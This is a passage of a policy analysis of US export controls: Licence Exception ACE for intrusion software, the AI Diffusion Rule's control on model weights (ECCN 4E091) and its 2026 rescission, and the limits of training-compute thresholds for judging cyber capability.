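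The 2017 exemption, which is based on purpose, suits exploits better than model weights, although both are dual-use. A researcher who reports a flaw sends information about it to someone who can fix it, and that information is much less useful to attackers after the fix. A company that receives weights to test its own software could later use them to attack someone else's. An exemption based on purpose makes more sense for hosted access, where the developer can still see what the customer is doing.

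Exploits and weights both cross borders over the internet, so a control on either depends mainly on exporters obeying the law. Closed weights are easier to control in this way than exploits. The American proposal would have affected many researchers and companies that exchange technical details routinely and often urgently. A licence requirement for closed weights would interrupt far fewer transfers, because only a few companies can train the most capable models and they have good commercial reasons not to share the weights. This advantage does not apply to open weights, because publication puts them in the public domain, which Wassenaar's lists exempt.

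Uneven adoption would weaken a control on weights more than it weakened the control on spyware. The EU applied the 2013 entries seven years before the United States did, and China never agreed to them. A spyware company usually keeps sending its customers updates and new exploits, so a government that starts licensing late can still interrupt the service. Weights need no such support, so a single state that allowed their export could undermine every other state's controls. Wassenaar could reduce that risk only if its members agreed to list weights, and any member, including Russia, could block the listing.

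## Licence Exception ACE: controlling cyber tools by end user, 2021 to 2022

The United States adopted the corrected Wassenaar entries on intrusion software in October 2021, with few changes to their wording. BIS's main addition was a new licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets sellers export the listed items to most of the world without applying for a licence. Whether a sale qualifies depends mainly on who will receive the item.

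The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the rule as a new restriction in its press release, *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021), but the rule was much milder than the 2015 proposal and attracted only 12 comments. BIS postponed the rule's start from January to 7 March 2022 and published a revised final rule in the Federal Register (2022) on 26 May.

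### The items covered

The US codes follow the numbering of the Wassenaar list:

| ECCN | Item |
|---|---|
| 4A005 | Systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software |
| 4D004 | Software specially designed or modified for the same tasks |
| 4D001.a | Software for developing or producing 4A005 or 4D004 items |
| 4E001.a | Technology for developing, producing or using any of the above |
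| 4E001.c | Technology for developing intrusion software itself |
| 5A001.j | Systems that search and analyse internet traffic across a national or large regional network |
| 5B001.a, 5D001.a, 5D001.c, 5E001.a | Test equipment, software and technology for 5A001.j systems |

The control list gives national security and anti-terrorism as the reasons for control, so exporters need a licence for almost every destination unless an exception applies.

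Many hacking tools don't need Licence Exception ACE because the control entries don't cover them. Like the Wassenaar list, the entries leave out exploits themselves, so an exporter classifies exploits as EAR99. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) add that the entries also exclude port scanners and scanners that find flaws without exploiting them.

A penetration-testing tool with working encryption stays in an older entry, 5D002, and its seller has to look to a different exception, ENC. Since commercial testing tools often encrypt their traffic, ACE covers fewer of them than its name suggests. At first, a seller could have escaped ACE's ban on exports for known misuse by adding encryption to a tool. BIS copied the ban into ENC in May 2022. *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022) describes this change as closing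 a potential loophole.

### How an exporter decides

The current text, in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, sorts recipients partly by BIS's country groups. Group E contains Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Group D has five columns, covering national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). In the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), China is in every Group D column except the nuclear one.

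An exporter with a listed item can work through the rule in this order:

1. **Embargoed destinations.** ACE does not cover exports to group E.
2. **Government end users.** ACE does not cover exports to a government end user of any country in group D, whichever column the country is in. The rule makes two small allowances for countries that are also in group A:6, which in August 2026 meant Israel and Taiwan. Their national incident response teams may receive listed items to deal with an attack, fix a flaw or support an investigation. Their police and courts may receive "digital artifacts", the traces that an intruder leaves on a system, if the victim is one of the favoured companies described in the next step.
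3. **Private recipients in the most restricted countries.** ACE does not normally cover exports to companies or individuals located in a D:1 or D:5 country, such as China or Russia. It makes an exception for "favorable treatment" end users, which are subsidiaries of US companies, banks and other financial firms, insurers, and civil health institutions. They may receive the intrusion items but not the network surveillance systems. ACE also allows exports for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, and deemed exports to people who are not government end users.
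4. **Known misuse.** ACE does not cover any export if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems without permission from the system's owner, operator or administrator.

A seller who passes all four steps may export without applying to BIS, unless another rule, such as sanctions on the buyer, forbids it. A seller who fails any step can still apply for a licence.

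The allowance for vulnerability disclosure does not cover governments in group D, but the 2017 exemption for technology applies to any recipient. An American researcher may therefore explain to a Chinese ministry how an exploit gets into its routers so that its staff can repair them, but she would need a licence to send the ministry the 4D004 tool that delivers the exploit.

### Three sales of the same tool

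An American company's penetration-testing tool that delivers exploits and controls the compromised machines falls under 4D004 if it has no encryption.

If a German bank wants to test its own network, the company may send it the tool without a licence because Germany is in neither group D nor group E. The bank's favoured status makes no difference there. It would matter for a bank in Shanghai, which could receive the tool although a Shanghai software company normally could not. Under the 2022 text, favoured end users also do not count as government end users. Read literally, this lets a Chinese state-owned commercial bank receive the tool under ACE too.

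The second buyer is the Saudi police. Saudi Arabia is in the chemical and missile columns of group D, and police are government end users, so the company must apply for a licence. German police could buy the tool under ACE to test their own systems. But if the company knew that they meant to break into suspects' phones, the ban on known misuse would apply, because the rule requires permission from the phone's owner, operator or administrator and has no exception for warrants. On that reading, ACE does not cover spyware sold to any police force for its usual purpose.

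A private researcher in China is the hardest customer to assess. The disclosure allowance covers the sale if she repairs flaws for a Chinese software company and needs the tool to fix one of them. If she wants to study the tool or improve her skills, the seller needs a licence, because BIS's guidance limits the allowance to recipients responsible for fixing the problem, and a general wish for better security is not enough. The allowance also does not apply if she is acting for a Chinese government agency, since she then counts as a government end user. If she lives in California and does not act for a government, the seller may share the tool's source code with her, because ACE permits that deemed export.

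### Industry's objections

The law firm DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) objected that ACE depended so heavily on the facts of each sale that it would help with only a narrow set of exports. By contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that about 1,010 shipments under the new entries would qualify for ACE and only 50 would need a licence application. These numbers are rough because BIS based them on total US exports of telecoms and computer services and an assumed value per shipment. They also don't measure how hard it is for a seller to tell which shipments qualify, which was much of DLA Piper's complaint.

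Several companies said that the October 2021 definition of "government end user" was vague. It covered any body providing "any governmental function or service", which left unclear whether a partly state-owned airline or telephone company counted. BIS agreed and added a list of examples. Utilities, internet providers, airlines, ports and railways now count if a government holds 25 per cent or more of the voting shares or can appoint most of the board. The same test applies to firms that make or sell items on Wassenaar's munitions list. The new definition is clearer but still broad, and a seller has to find out who owns its customer.

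BIS made fewer concessions on individuals. One company warned that the restriction on people acting for a government would discourage work with foreign researchers and bug bounty hunters, since companies would have to check each person's affiliations before talking to them. BIS accepted that some checks would be necessary but kept the restriction, because a government in group D could otherwise obtain the tools through a contractor. Its guidance illustrates the difficulty with the example of an American security specialist, who may train a private partner's incident response staff in a D:1 country under ACE but needs a licence if local officials, or consultants working for them, will also attend.

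Other commenters wanted a wider allowance for research, because researchers often exchange information unrelated to fixing a particular flaw. BIS did not change the definitions, replying that much of this exchange, such as describing attackers' tactics or naming products with flaws, had never needed a licence. That answers only part of the complaint, because two researchers who privately compare methods of writing exploits may still be exchanging controlled technology, unless they intend to publish the results and the work qualifies as fundamental research.

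BIS put the annual cost of the rule at $2,520, assuming 170 licence applications at about half an hour each and $30 an hour. It assigned no cost to exports under ACE because they require no form. One commenter called the figure a gross underestimate, and BIS answered that nobody had supplied a better one. The commenter was probably right, since sellers who use ACE still have to check their customers, and the rule relies on those checks.

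### Changes up to August 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not amend the text of ACE between May 2022 and August 2026, but it changed which countries are in the groups on which ACE depends. In February 2026 it removed Cambodia from the arms embargo column (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). This made no difference under ACE, because Cambodia remained in the national security column. Cyprus was in group D in 2024 but is no longer in that group in the August 2026 version of BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*.

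A more important change came in July 2026, when BIS removed the United Arab Emirates from the chemical and missile columns, the only two in which it appeared. In the Federal Register notice *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS based the decision on military and commercial ties and the country's own export controls. The notice mentions ACE only briefly. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) that, on the face of the new table, Emirati government bodies can now receive cyber tools under ACE.

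BIS was more careful with advanced chips, keeping the licence requirement for the Emirates except where the recipients were government agencies or companies it had approved by name. It added no list of approved recipients for ACE. A police force in Abu Dhabi that needed a licence for a 4D004 tool in June 2026 could therefore receive the same tool without one in August, as long as the seller had no reason to expect misuse.

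### Applying the same method to AI models

Controls on end users work only if the seller knows who the recipient is, can check what the recipient tells it, and can expect the recipient not to pass the item on. A company selling commercial testing software usually knows its customers and can look up their owners, but it has less influence over what happens after the sale. ACE's restrictions also apply to re-exports, so the German bank would need a licence to resell the tool to the Saudi police, but BIS might never learn of the resale.

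A developer that hosts an AI model on its own servers is in a better position than the software company to control how its product is used. It can verify customers before giving them access. Customers never receive the model, so they can resell only their accounts and the model's answers. The seller of a tool must judge at export what the buyer will do with it, but the host of a model can keep checking afterwards. A customer may still hide an attack by splitting it into innocent-looking requests.

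ACE itself would do little to require such checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security advises that running a penetration-testing tool from a server in the United States is not an export, even when the client is abroad, and that the EAR do not control services. The model's answers could be exports. If a model explained to a customer in China how to develop an exploit, the explanation might be controlled technology under 4E001.c, yet these entries would not apply if the model supplied the finished exploit. A government that wanted to license hosted access by end user would need a specific rule. The trusted-partner exemption of 26 June 2026, part of the US action against two Anthropic models, also distinguishes between recipients.

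Sending closed weights to a vetted company falls between hosted access and publication. The developer knows the company and can investigate it, but the company then holds a complete copy, and one theft or unauthorised transfer would give unvetted people the model.

A developer that publishes weights for download cannot meet any of the conditions, because it does not know who is downloading the file. People could lie on a registration form, and anyone who had the file could post it elsewhere without one. Current law does not require the developer to meet the conditions, because published software is outside the EAR and ACE therefore does not apply. BIS accepted the same gap for intrusion tools. If the American company posted its testing tool on an open website, the Saudi police could download it without a licence.

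## The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights and its rescission, 2025 to 2026

Licence Exception ACE sorts the buyers of hacking tools by who they are and where they are based. In January 2025 BIS applied a similar method to the weights of the most capable AI models. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips. The part on weights added entry ECCN 4E091 to the Commerce Control List and required a licence to send the weights it covered to any country. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

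### Why BIS controlled closed weights and spared open ones

BIS reasoned that a model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse engineer, but that the model is useless without its weights. Producing an advanced model's weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more. A government or criminal group that could get neither the weights nor the chips could not use the model independently. BIS put both controls in one rule because a country denied the weights could otherwise have bought chips and trained its own model.

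BIS cited hacking as one of several dangers. It warned that people with direct access to weights might develop "AI agents capable of conducting advanced cyberattacks". It also said that developers build in safeguards against helping with cyber weapons, and that these are easier to remove for someone who has the weights. But the passages on hacking are short. BIS explained in some detail how a model might help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, but it did not do the same for a cyberattack or estimate how much a model would add to what attackers could already do.

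BIS did not try to control existing models. Some models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations had "shown concerning capabilities", but models below that threshold were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so BIS thought controls on them would be ineffective. It expected the next generation to lower the barriers to dangerous activities significantly. Keeping those weights in few hands would give officials and developers time to understand each generation's risks and prepare safeguards before the weights spread. BIS aimed to delay the spread of capability and accepted that increasingly powerful models would keep appearing abroad.

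BIS gave two reasons for leaving open-weight models uncontrolled. First, it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because closed developers had private methods that got more out of the same computation. Second, small groups could use open weights to study safety and develop defences against cyberattacks, and small companies had built many of the leading translation applications on them. BIS concluded that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models".

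The first reason would no longer apply if open models caught up, as the word "currently" implies. BIS said the government would keep monitoring the risks of open models and consider how to respond if those risks grew.

### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The entry covered the "parameters" of a closed-weight model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS defined parameters as any values learned in training. It counted all later training, such as fine-tuning, towards the total, but not operations used to collect or prepare the training data. A developer that trained a closed model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^25 would have reached 1.1 × 10^26 and needed a licence to export its weights.

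BIS called training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available. It meant general performance, so it is unclear how well the compute threshold tracked hacking ability.

The licence requirement applied to exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties within a foreign country. BIS imposed no new restrictions on hosted access, whether through chatbots or through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let customers' software send requests to a model. BIS presented this as an advantage because people everywhere could keep using the most advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places. This approach also left it to developers to stop customers abroad from using hosted access for hacking.

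BIS also relaxed the deemed-export rule for AI companies. Companies based in the United States or in the favoured countries described below needed no licence to give permanent regular employees of any nationality access to controlled weights. A Chinese engineer on the permanent staff of a Californian developer, for example, could work with them. This spared the companies serious disruption, because they employ many foreign nationals, but left them to rely on their own security to prevent theft by insiders.

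BIS told American cloud providers to treat it as a red flag if the US subsidiary of a company based outside the favoured countries wanted them to train a model and hand over the weights. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. A provider that ignored the warning risked liability for helping with an unlicensed export.

### Who could receive the weights

BIS named 18 foreign destinations that it considered low-risk: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. It said their governments had taken steps to prevent the diversion of advanced technology.

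Companies from these places could receive controlled weights without applying, under a new licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy of most of the regulation, sets out the conditions:

- The recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 destinations.
- The recipient was located outside Macau and outside the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China and Russia.
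- The recipient would store the weights in a facility that met specified security standards.

Whether a company needed a licence to hold a controlled model's weights depended mainly on its home country. A British bank could keep them in a secure data centre in Singapore or Poland without a licence, but a Polish bank needed one to keep the same weights in London, because Poland was not on the list of exempt countries.

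A company that did not qualify for the AIA license exception could still apply for a license, but BIS described its policy on applications inconsistently. BIS wrote on one page of its explanation that it planned to presume denial for every application involving weights, but on the next page it limited that presumption to destinations not on the list and said it would presume approval for listed ones. Under the regulation itself, the presumption of denial applied to end users whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the listed destinations, regardless of where the weights were going.

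If the Polish bank had applied to keep weights in London, the first page and the regulation would have pointed to refusal, but the second page would have pointed to approval because the United Kingdom was on the list. If a German carmaker had wanted the weights at its plant in Shanghai, both pages would have pointed to refusal, but the regulation set no presumption against a German company. The conflict had no practical effect because the rule was never enforced.

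### Security conditions abroad

BIS gave companies until January 2026 to meet the security standards for storing weights, which AGORA reproduces as part of the guidelines for approved data centres. The facility had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud systems that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server area could have no windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion detection system and a response time of 15 minutes.

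Other conditions dealt with theft over a network. The company had to keep the weights on dedicated machines that held no other organisation's data. It had to work out the data rate each connection to those machines needed in normal use, and block anything faster. If a connection was fast enough to leak all the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API. A one-terabyte file would leak in six months at about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection, so nearly every useful connection would have needed such an API.

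The operator also had to screen everyone who could enter the data centre unescorted and exclude people who had worked for the government, army or intelligence services of Macau or an arms-embargoed country. It had to run a programme to detect insider threats.

These were probably the rule's most useful provisions for limiting cyber capability, since they addressed theft directly. But they applied only to exports, so a developer that kept its weights in its own American data centres did not have to meet them, although a thief could copy the weights there just as easily.

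### Models made outside the United States

The foreign direct product rule for weights extended the same rules to models above the threshold that developers abroad had trained on controlled advanced chips. BIS claimed jurisdiction over these models, but their developers did not always need a licence to export them. For example, a French company could use AIA, as an American exporter could, to send its weights to a secure Japanese recipient.

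If the French company wanted to send the weights to a customer in Brazil, it would have needed a US license, which BIS would normally have denied. The same presumption of denial would have applied to a transfer between two Brazilian companies inside Brazil. The rule reached this far because BIS was concerned about diversion, and a stolen French model would help an attacker as much as a stolen American one. Foreign governments would also have seen their own companies asking the United States for permission to sell their own work.

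### The exemptions, and a threshold that rose with open releases

BIS wrote the exemptions into two notes to the entry.

- **Published weights.** ECCN 4E091 did not cover the parameters of any model that someone had "published" in the sense of the EAR.
- **Models developed from published weights.** It did not cover the result of further training on published weights if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations, or no more than 25 per cent of the operations defined in the second note, whichever was higher.
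- **Closed models behind the open frontier.** Under the second note, it did not cover a model trained with fewer operations than the number needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, judged on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks.

The last exemption made the threshold move. Let *N* be the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published model. A closed model needed a licence only if its training compute reached 10^26 and also reached *N*, so the working threshold was the larger of the two. The natural reading of the fine-tuning exemption makes its limit the larger of 2 × 10^25 and a quarter of *N*. The two limits therefore rise together once open models become good enough:

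| Operations needed to match the best open model (*N*) | Closed models controlled from | Extra training allowed on published weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 10^27 | 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

Suppose an American developer had a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and another company then published one that would take 4 × 10^26 operations to match. The control would immediately stop covering the closed model. The definition of "published" depends on whether the public can get the file, not on who released it, so a Chinese company could have removed American models from control by publishing a better one.

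BIS's reasoning was sensible, since nobody has much cause to steal a model when anyone can download a stronger one. In effect, BIS built foreign availability into the entry, so the control would shrink as substitutes appeared without officials having to amend the rule. But this meant 4E091 could protect only closed models that were stronger than the best open ones, and it would have covered almost nothing if open models had caught up.

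The test was also looser than this reasoning required. In its explanation, BIS described the exemption as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the note's test was based on the number of operations used to train them. BIS had observed that closed developers' private methods gave them more capability for the same computation. A developer with such methods might therefore have trained a closed model stronger than any open one with fewer than *N* operations, especially if officials estimated *N* from publicly known methods.

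Another difficulty is that the note relied on an aggregate of benchmarks. A closed model that was exceptionally good at finding software flaws, but ordinary at everything else, could have lost its controlled status when an open model overtook it on average, even though the open model would not have given attackers the same ability to find flaws.

The allowance for further training was also generous. BIS described it as a relatively small amount of computation, but even the minimum, 2 × 10^25 operations, was a fifth of the threshold for a controlled model. The exemption applied regardless of what the extra training was for. A company could have taken a published model, used the whole allowance to teach it to write exploits, kept the result private and exported it without a licence under 4E091. The closed model described earlier crossed the threshold when its developer added 2 × 10^25 operations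 to 9 × 10^25. The same extra training would have left the model exempt if the developer had started from published weights of the same size.

Exporters could decide for themselves whether the second note covered their model, using guidance on BIS's website or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. They could also ask BIS for a ruling. The guidelines for data centres ended with a separate clause confirming that none of them applied to the intentional publication of weights, data or code.

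### The case for the rule and the objections to it

The Biden administration presented the rule as a way to spread American AI safely. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said it would help build a trusted technology ecosystem around the world and protect the country against AI's security risks without compromising innovation, according to Global Relay's *New US framework for AI diffusion*. A White House fact sheet, quoted by SecureWorld (2025), put the commercial aim more plainly, saying the world's AI should "run on American rails".

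The control on weights had specific merits. It affected few companies, did not restrict hosted access, and let firms from 18 allied places hold weights if they protected them. BIS also had good reason to examine the first transfer closely, because weights are so easy to copy.

Industry's public objections were mostly about chips. When BIS announced the rule, Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips used for AI, argued that it would damage American competitiveness by restricting ordinary commercial hardware. Microsoft warned the next month that countries left out of the favoured group would turn to Chinese suppliers.

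BIS had capped chip exports under ordinary licences to each country that was neither favoured nor embargoed at 790 million units of processing performance from 2025 to 2027. This equals about 165,000 chips at the main control threshold of 4,800 units. Approved data-centre companies could install more, but BIS set their limits to keep them roughly a year behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models.

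Allied governments objected to the list. It included only ten of the 27 EU members and left out countries such as Poland, Portugal and Austria, although goods move freely within the EU. On the day of the announcement, two European commissioners complained that the rule restricted chip sales to some member states, and said that European purchases were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

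The European complaint was stronger for chips, which the excluded countries wanted to buy in large numbers, than for weights. Developers of closed models seldom hand their weights to anyone, and customers in Warsaw could use the same hosted models as customers in Berlin. But the list gave excluded governments little reason to help enforce a shared control on weights. A government off the list could earn up to double its chip allowance by giving the United States assurances about security. Its companies would still have faced a presumption of denial for weights, because BIS tied the licence exception for weights to the original list.

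### An unenforced rule, May 2025 to November 2026

The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* names Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, as the official who gave the instruction not to enforce it. The department called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it was acting to keep the United States at the forefront of AI. The same day, it published guidance on using advanced chips to train AI models, preventing the diversion of those chips, and the risks of using certain Chinese chips.

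The press release left the regulations unchanged, though it was often reported as a repeal. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS promised to formalise the rescission later in the Federal Register and to issue a replacement rule. The department was unclear about how far it had gone. It wrote in the web version of the announcement that it had "announced" a rescission, but in a PDF dated a day earlier that it had "initiated" one.

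On 19 November 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act required the agency to send it to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before it could take effect, and Congress could then use a special procedure to reject it.

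Commerce replied in January 2026 that the press release was only a first step towards rescission and a notice of how the department meant to use its enforcement discretion. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued on 12 May, GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final, so there was nothing for Congress to review. But it found that the refusal to enforce was final, because it applied to everyone, took effect at once and was not part of a continuing procedure. GAO concluded that the refusal was a rule and that Commerce had to submit it to Congress.

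GAO also confirmed that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, and noted that the refusal to enforce it directly affected how the government regulated model weights. But GAO cannot order a department to enforce a regulation, and its decision did not revive the control.

The weights control therefore remained law, but the government had promised not to enforce it. In the summer of 2026, a company still needed a licence under the regulations to send controlled weights to a partner in Brazil, but BIS had told its officers to take no action. Pillsbury said companies were left to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. The cautious course was to comply, since a government can change an enforcement policy faster than a regulation.

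Chip exporters were also unsure whether a licence requirement from 2023 had survived the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. Baker McKenzie reports that BIS had to clarify on 31 May 2026 that companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries still needed a licence for advanced chips, wherever those companies were located.

The text of the rule probably explains their doubt. BIS had rewritten the provision on these companies to list only the less powerful controlled chips, since the new worldwide requirement would cover the more powerful ones. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, a literal reader could conclude that no enforced requirement covered the more powerful chips. BIS could point to the older rule to cover those chips, but there was no older rule for weights, because 4E091 was new in January 2025.

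The formal rescission also came later than planned. Miller & Chevalier noted that BIS's regulatory plan for 2026 scheduled it for the end of the fiscal year, 30 September. On 26 August the conditions on storing controlled weights were still in the regulations, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade rules. The government's June 2026 order against two Anthropic models therefore came while a general control on weights was still in the regulations but unenforced.

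### The formal rescission of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a notice published and effective on 19 November that mainly restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. In the summary, BIS "formally rescinds the regulations implementing the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule" and states that the rule "has never been enforced".

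The summary does not mention model weights or ECCN 4E091. BIS describes the rescission as covering the worldwide licence requirement and the "other regulatory changes" that the Diffusion Rule had made. ECCN 4E091 was one of those changes, so this description implies that it was rescinded too. The list of amended regulations supports this reading. It includes Part 774, which contains the control list where 4E091 was added, and the parts that held the licence requirement for weights, the AIA exception, the claim of jurisdiction over foreign-made models and the storage conditions.

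The notice's summary also doesn't include a new control on weights to replace 4E091. Without 4E091, a closed model's weights are normally EAR99 again, whatever its training compute, and the developer can send them to most of the world without a licence. The security conditions for storing weights abroad also lose their legal force. BIS can still require a licence from a particular developer through an is-informed letter, but it has to choose the company and the model itself, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have covered any closed model above the compute threshold.

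## Whether a training-compute threshold picks out dangerous cyber capability

BIS never enforced its threshold of 10^26 operations, but California has since used the same number in its frontier AI law, SB 53. A government replacing ECCN 4E091 would have to decide whether to reuse that threshold. Training compute has always been an indirect measure of a model's hacking ability, and it has become less reliable since January 2025.

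### Why regulators count operations

A developer plans a training run around a number of chips and weeks, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will use before it starts. Officials can write a compute threshold into a rule without agreeing on what dangerous hacking skill is or how to test for it. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, officials reviewing the state's definition each year must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) reports that the state's expert working group thought compute thresholds might be the "most attractive option" for policymakers.

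Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text its developer trained it on can estimate the compute with one multiplication:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Processing a token takes about two operations for each weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more.

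In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the 10^26 threshold. A model of that size would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, a design called mixture of experts, and the formula then counts only the active ones. Applied to sizes and token counts that Chinese developers have published, it gives much lower totals:

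| Open-weight model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |

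These estimates leave out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the developer rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. But each of the three Chinese developers could have used 20 times as much compute for the first stage and stayed below 10^26. The models are old by late-2026 standards, but they were among the strongest open models of their time.

### Frontier models below the line

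The evidence hardest to reconcile with the threshold comes from Anthropic, a company it was meant to cover. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

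*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification by another Anthropic co-founder that the figure covers reinforcement learning and other later training. It is therefore comparable with the legal definitions, since both BIS and California counted later training. If BIS had enforced 4E091, Anthropic could have sent the weights of several leading models to most of the world without a licence under that entry.

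Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute of frontier models from prices and hardware, says in a comment on the same post that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more than 10^26. He guesses that the models below the threshold are mainly from the smaller Opus line. If he is right, the threshold would have covered the two models that worried the US government most in June 2026 and missed others that were nearly as capable. However, Nesov had earlier estimated about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, and revised that after the disclosure. When a developer does not publish a model's size and training data, even a careful outsider's estimate can put the model on the wrong side of the threshold.

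Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article on the disclosure, he thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any one training run. He still thinks compute matters. Developers need enormous amounts of it for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning, but much of that is not counted in the total for a single model.

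Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models shows how much the later stage of training can contribute. The first stage, pretraining, teaches a model to predict text, and loss measures its prediction error, so lower is better. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, 0.904, and o3 had 0.902. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. These figures don't test the compute threshold directly, because loss is not a count of operations, but they show that a model can be stronger after pretraining and still weaker when finished. The timing of recent progress also fits a large contribution from the later stage. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the growth rate of the best scores nearly doubled in April 2024, roughly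 when developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length.

### What better algorithms do to a fixed number

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the compute needed for a given level of capability falls. They first placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Then they assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training operations *F* like this:

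*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe gave an average *k* of 0.168 across three generations of Llama. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

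Over two years that becomes a factor of 36. A capability that took 10^26 operations when BIS published its rule in January 2025 would take about 2.8 × 10^24 in January 2027, less than a tenth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A developer that used 10^26 operations in 2027 would get a capability that would have required 3.6 × 10^27 two years earlier. BIS's provision for open models could raise the threshold as those models improved, but the entry had no mechanism for lowering it.

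The sixfold figure is only a central estimate, and Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 to 50. The choice of Llama generation alone changes it a great deal:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Operations needed after two years for what took 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | Bottom of the range | 10^26 |
| 4× | Llama 2 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 6× | Central estimate | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 20× | Llama 3.1 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
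| 50× | Top of the range | 4 × 10^22 |

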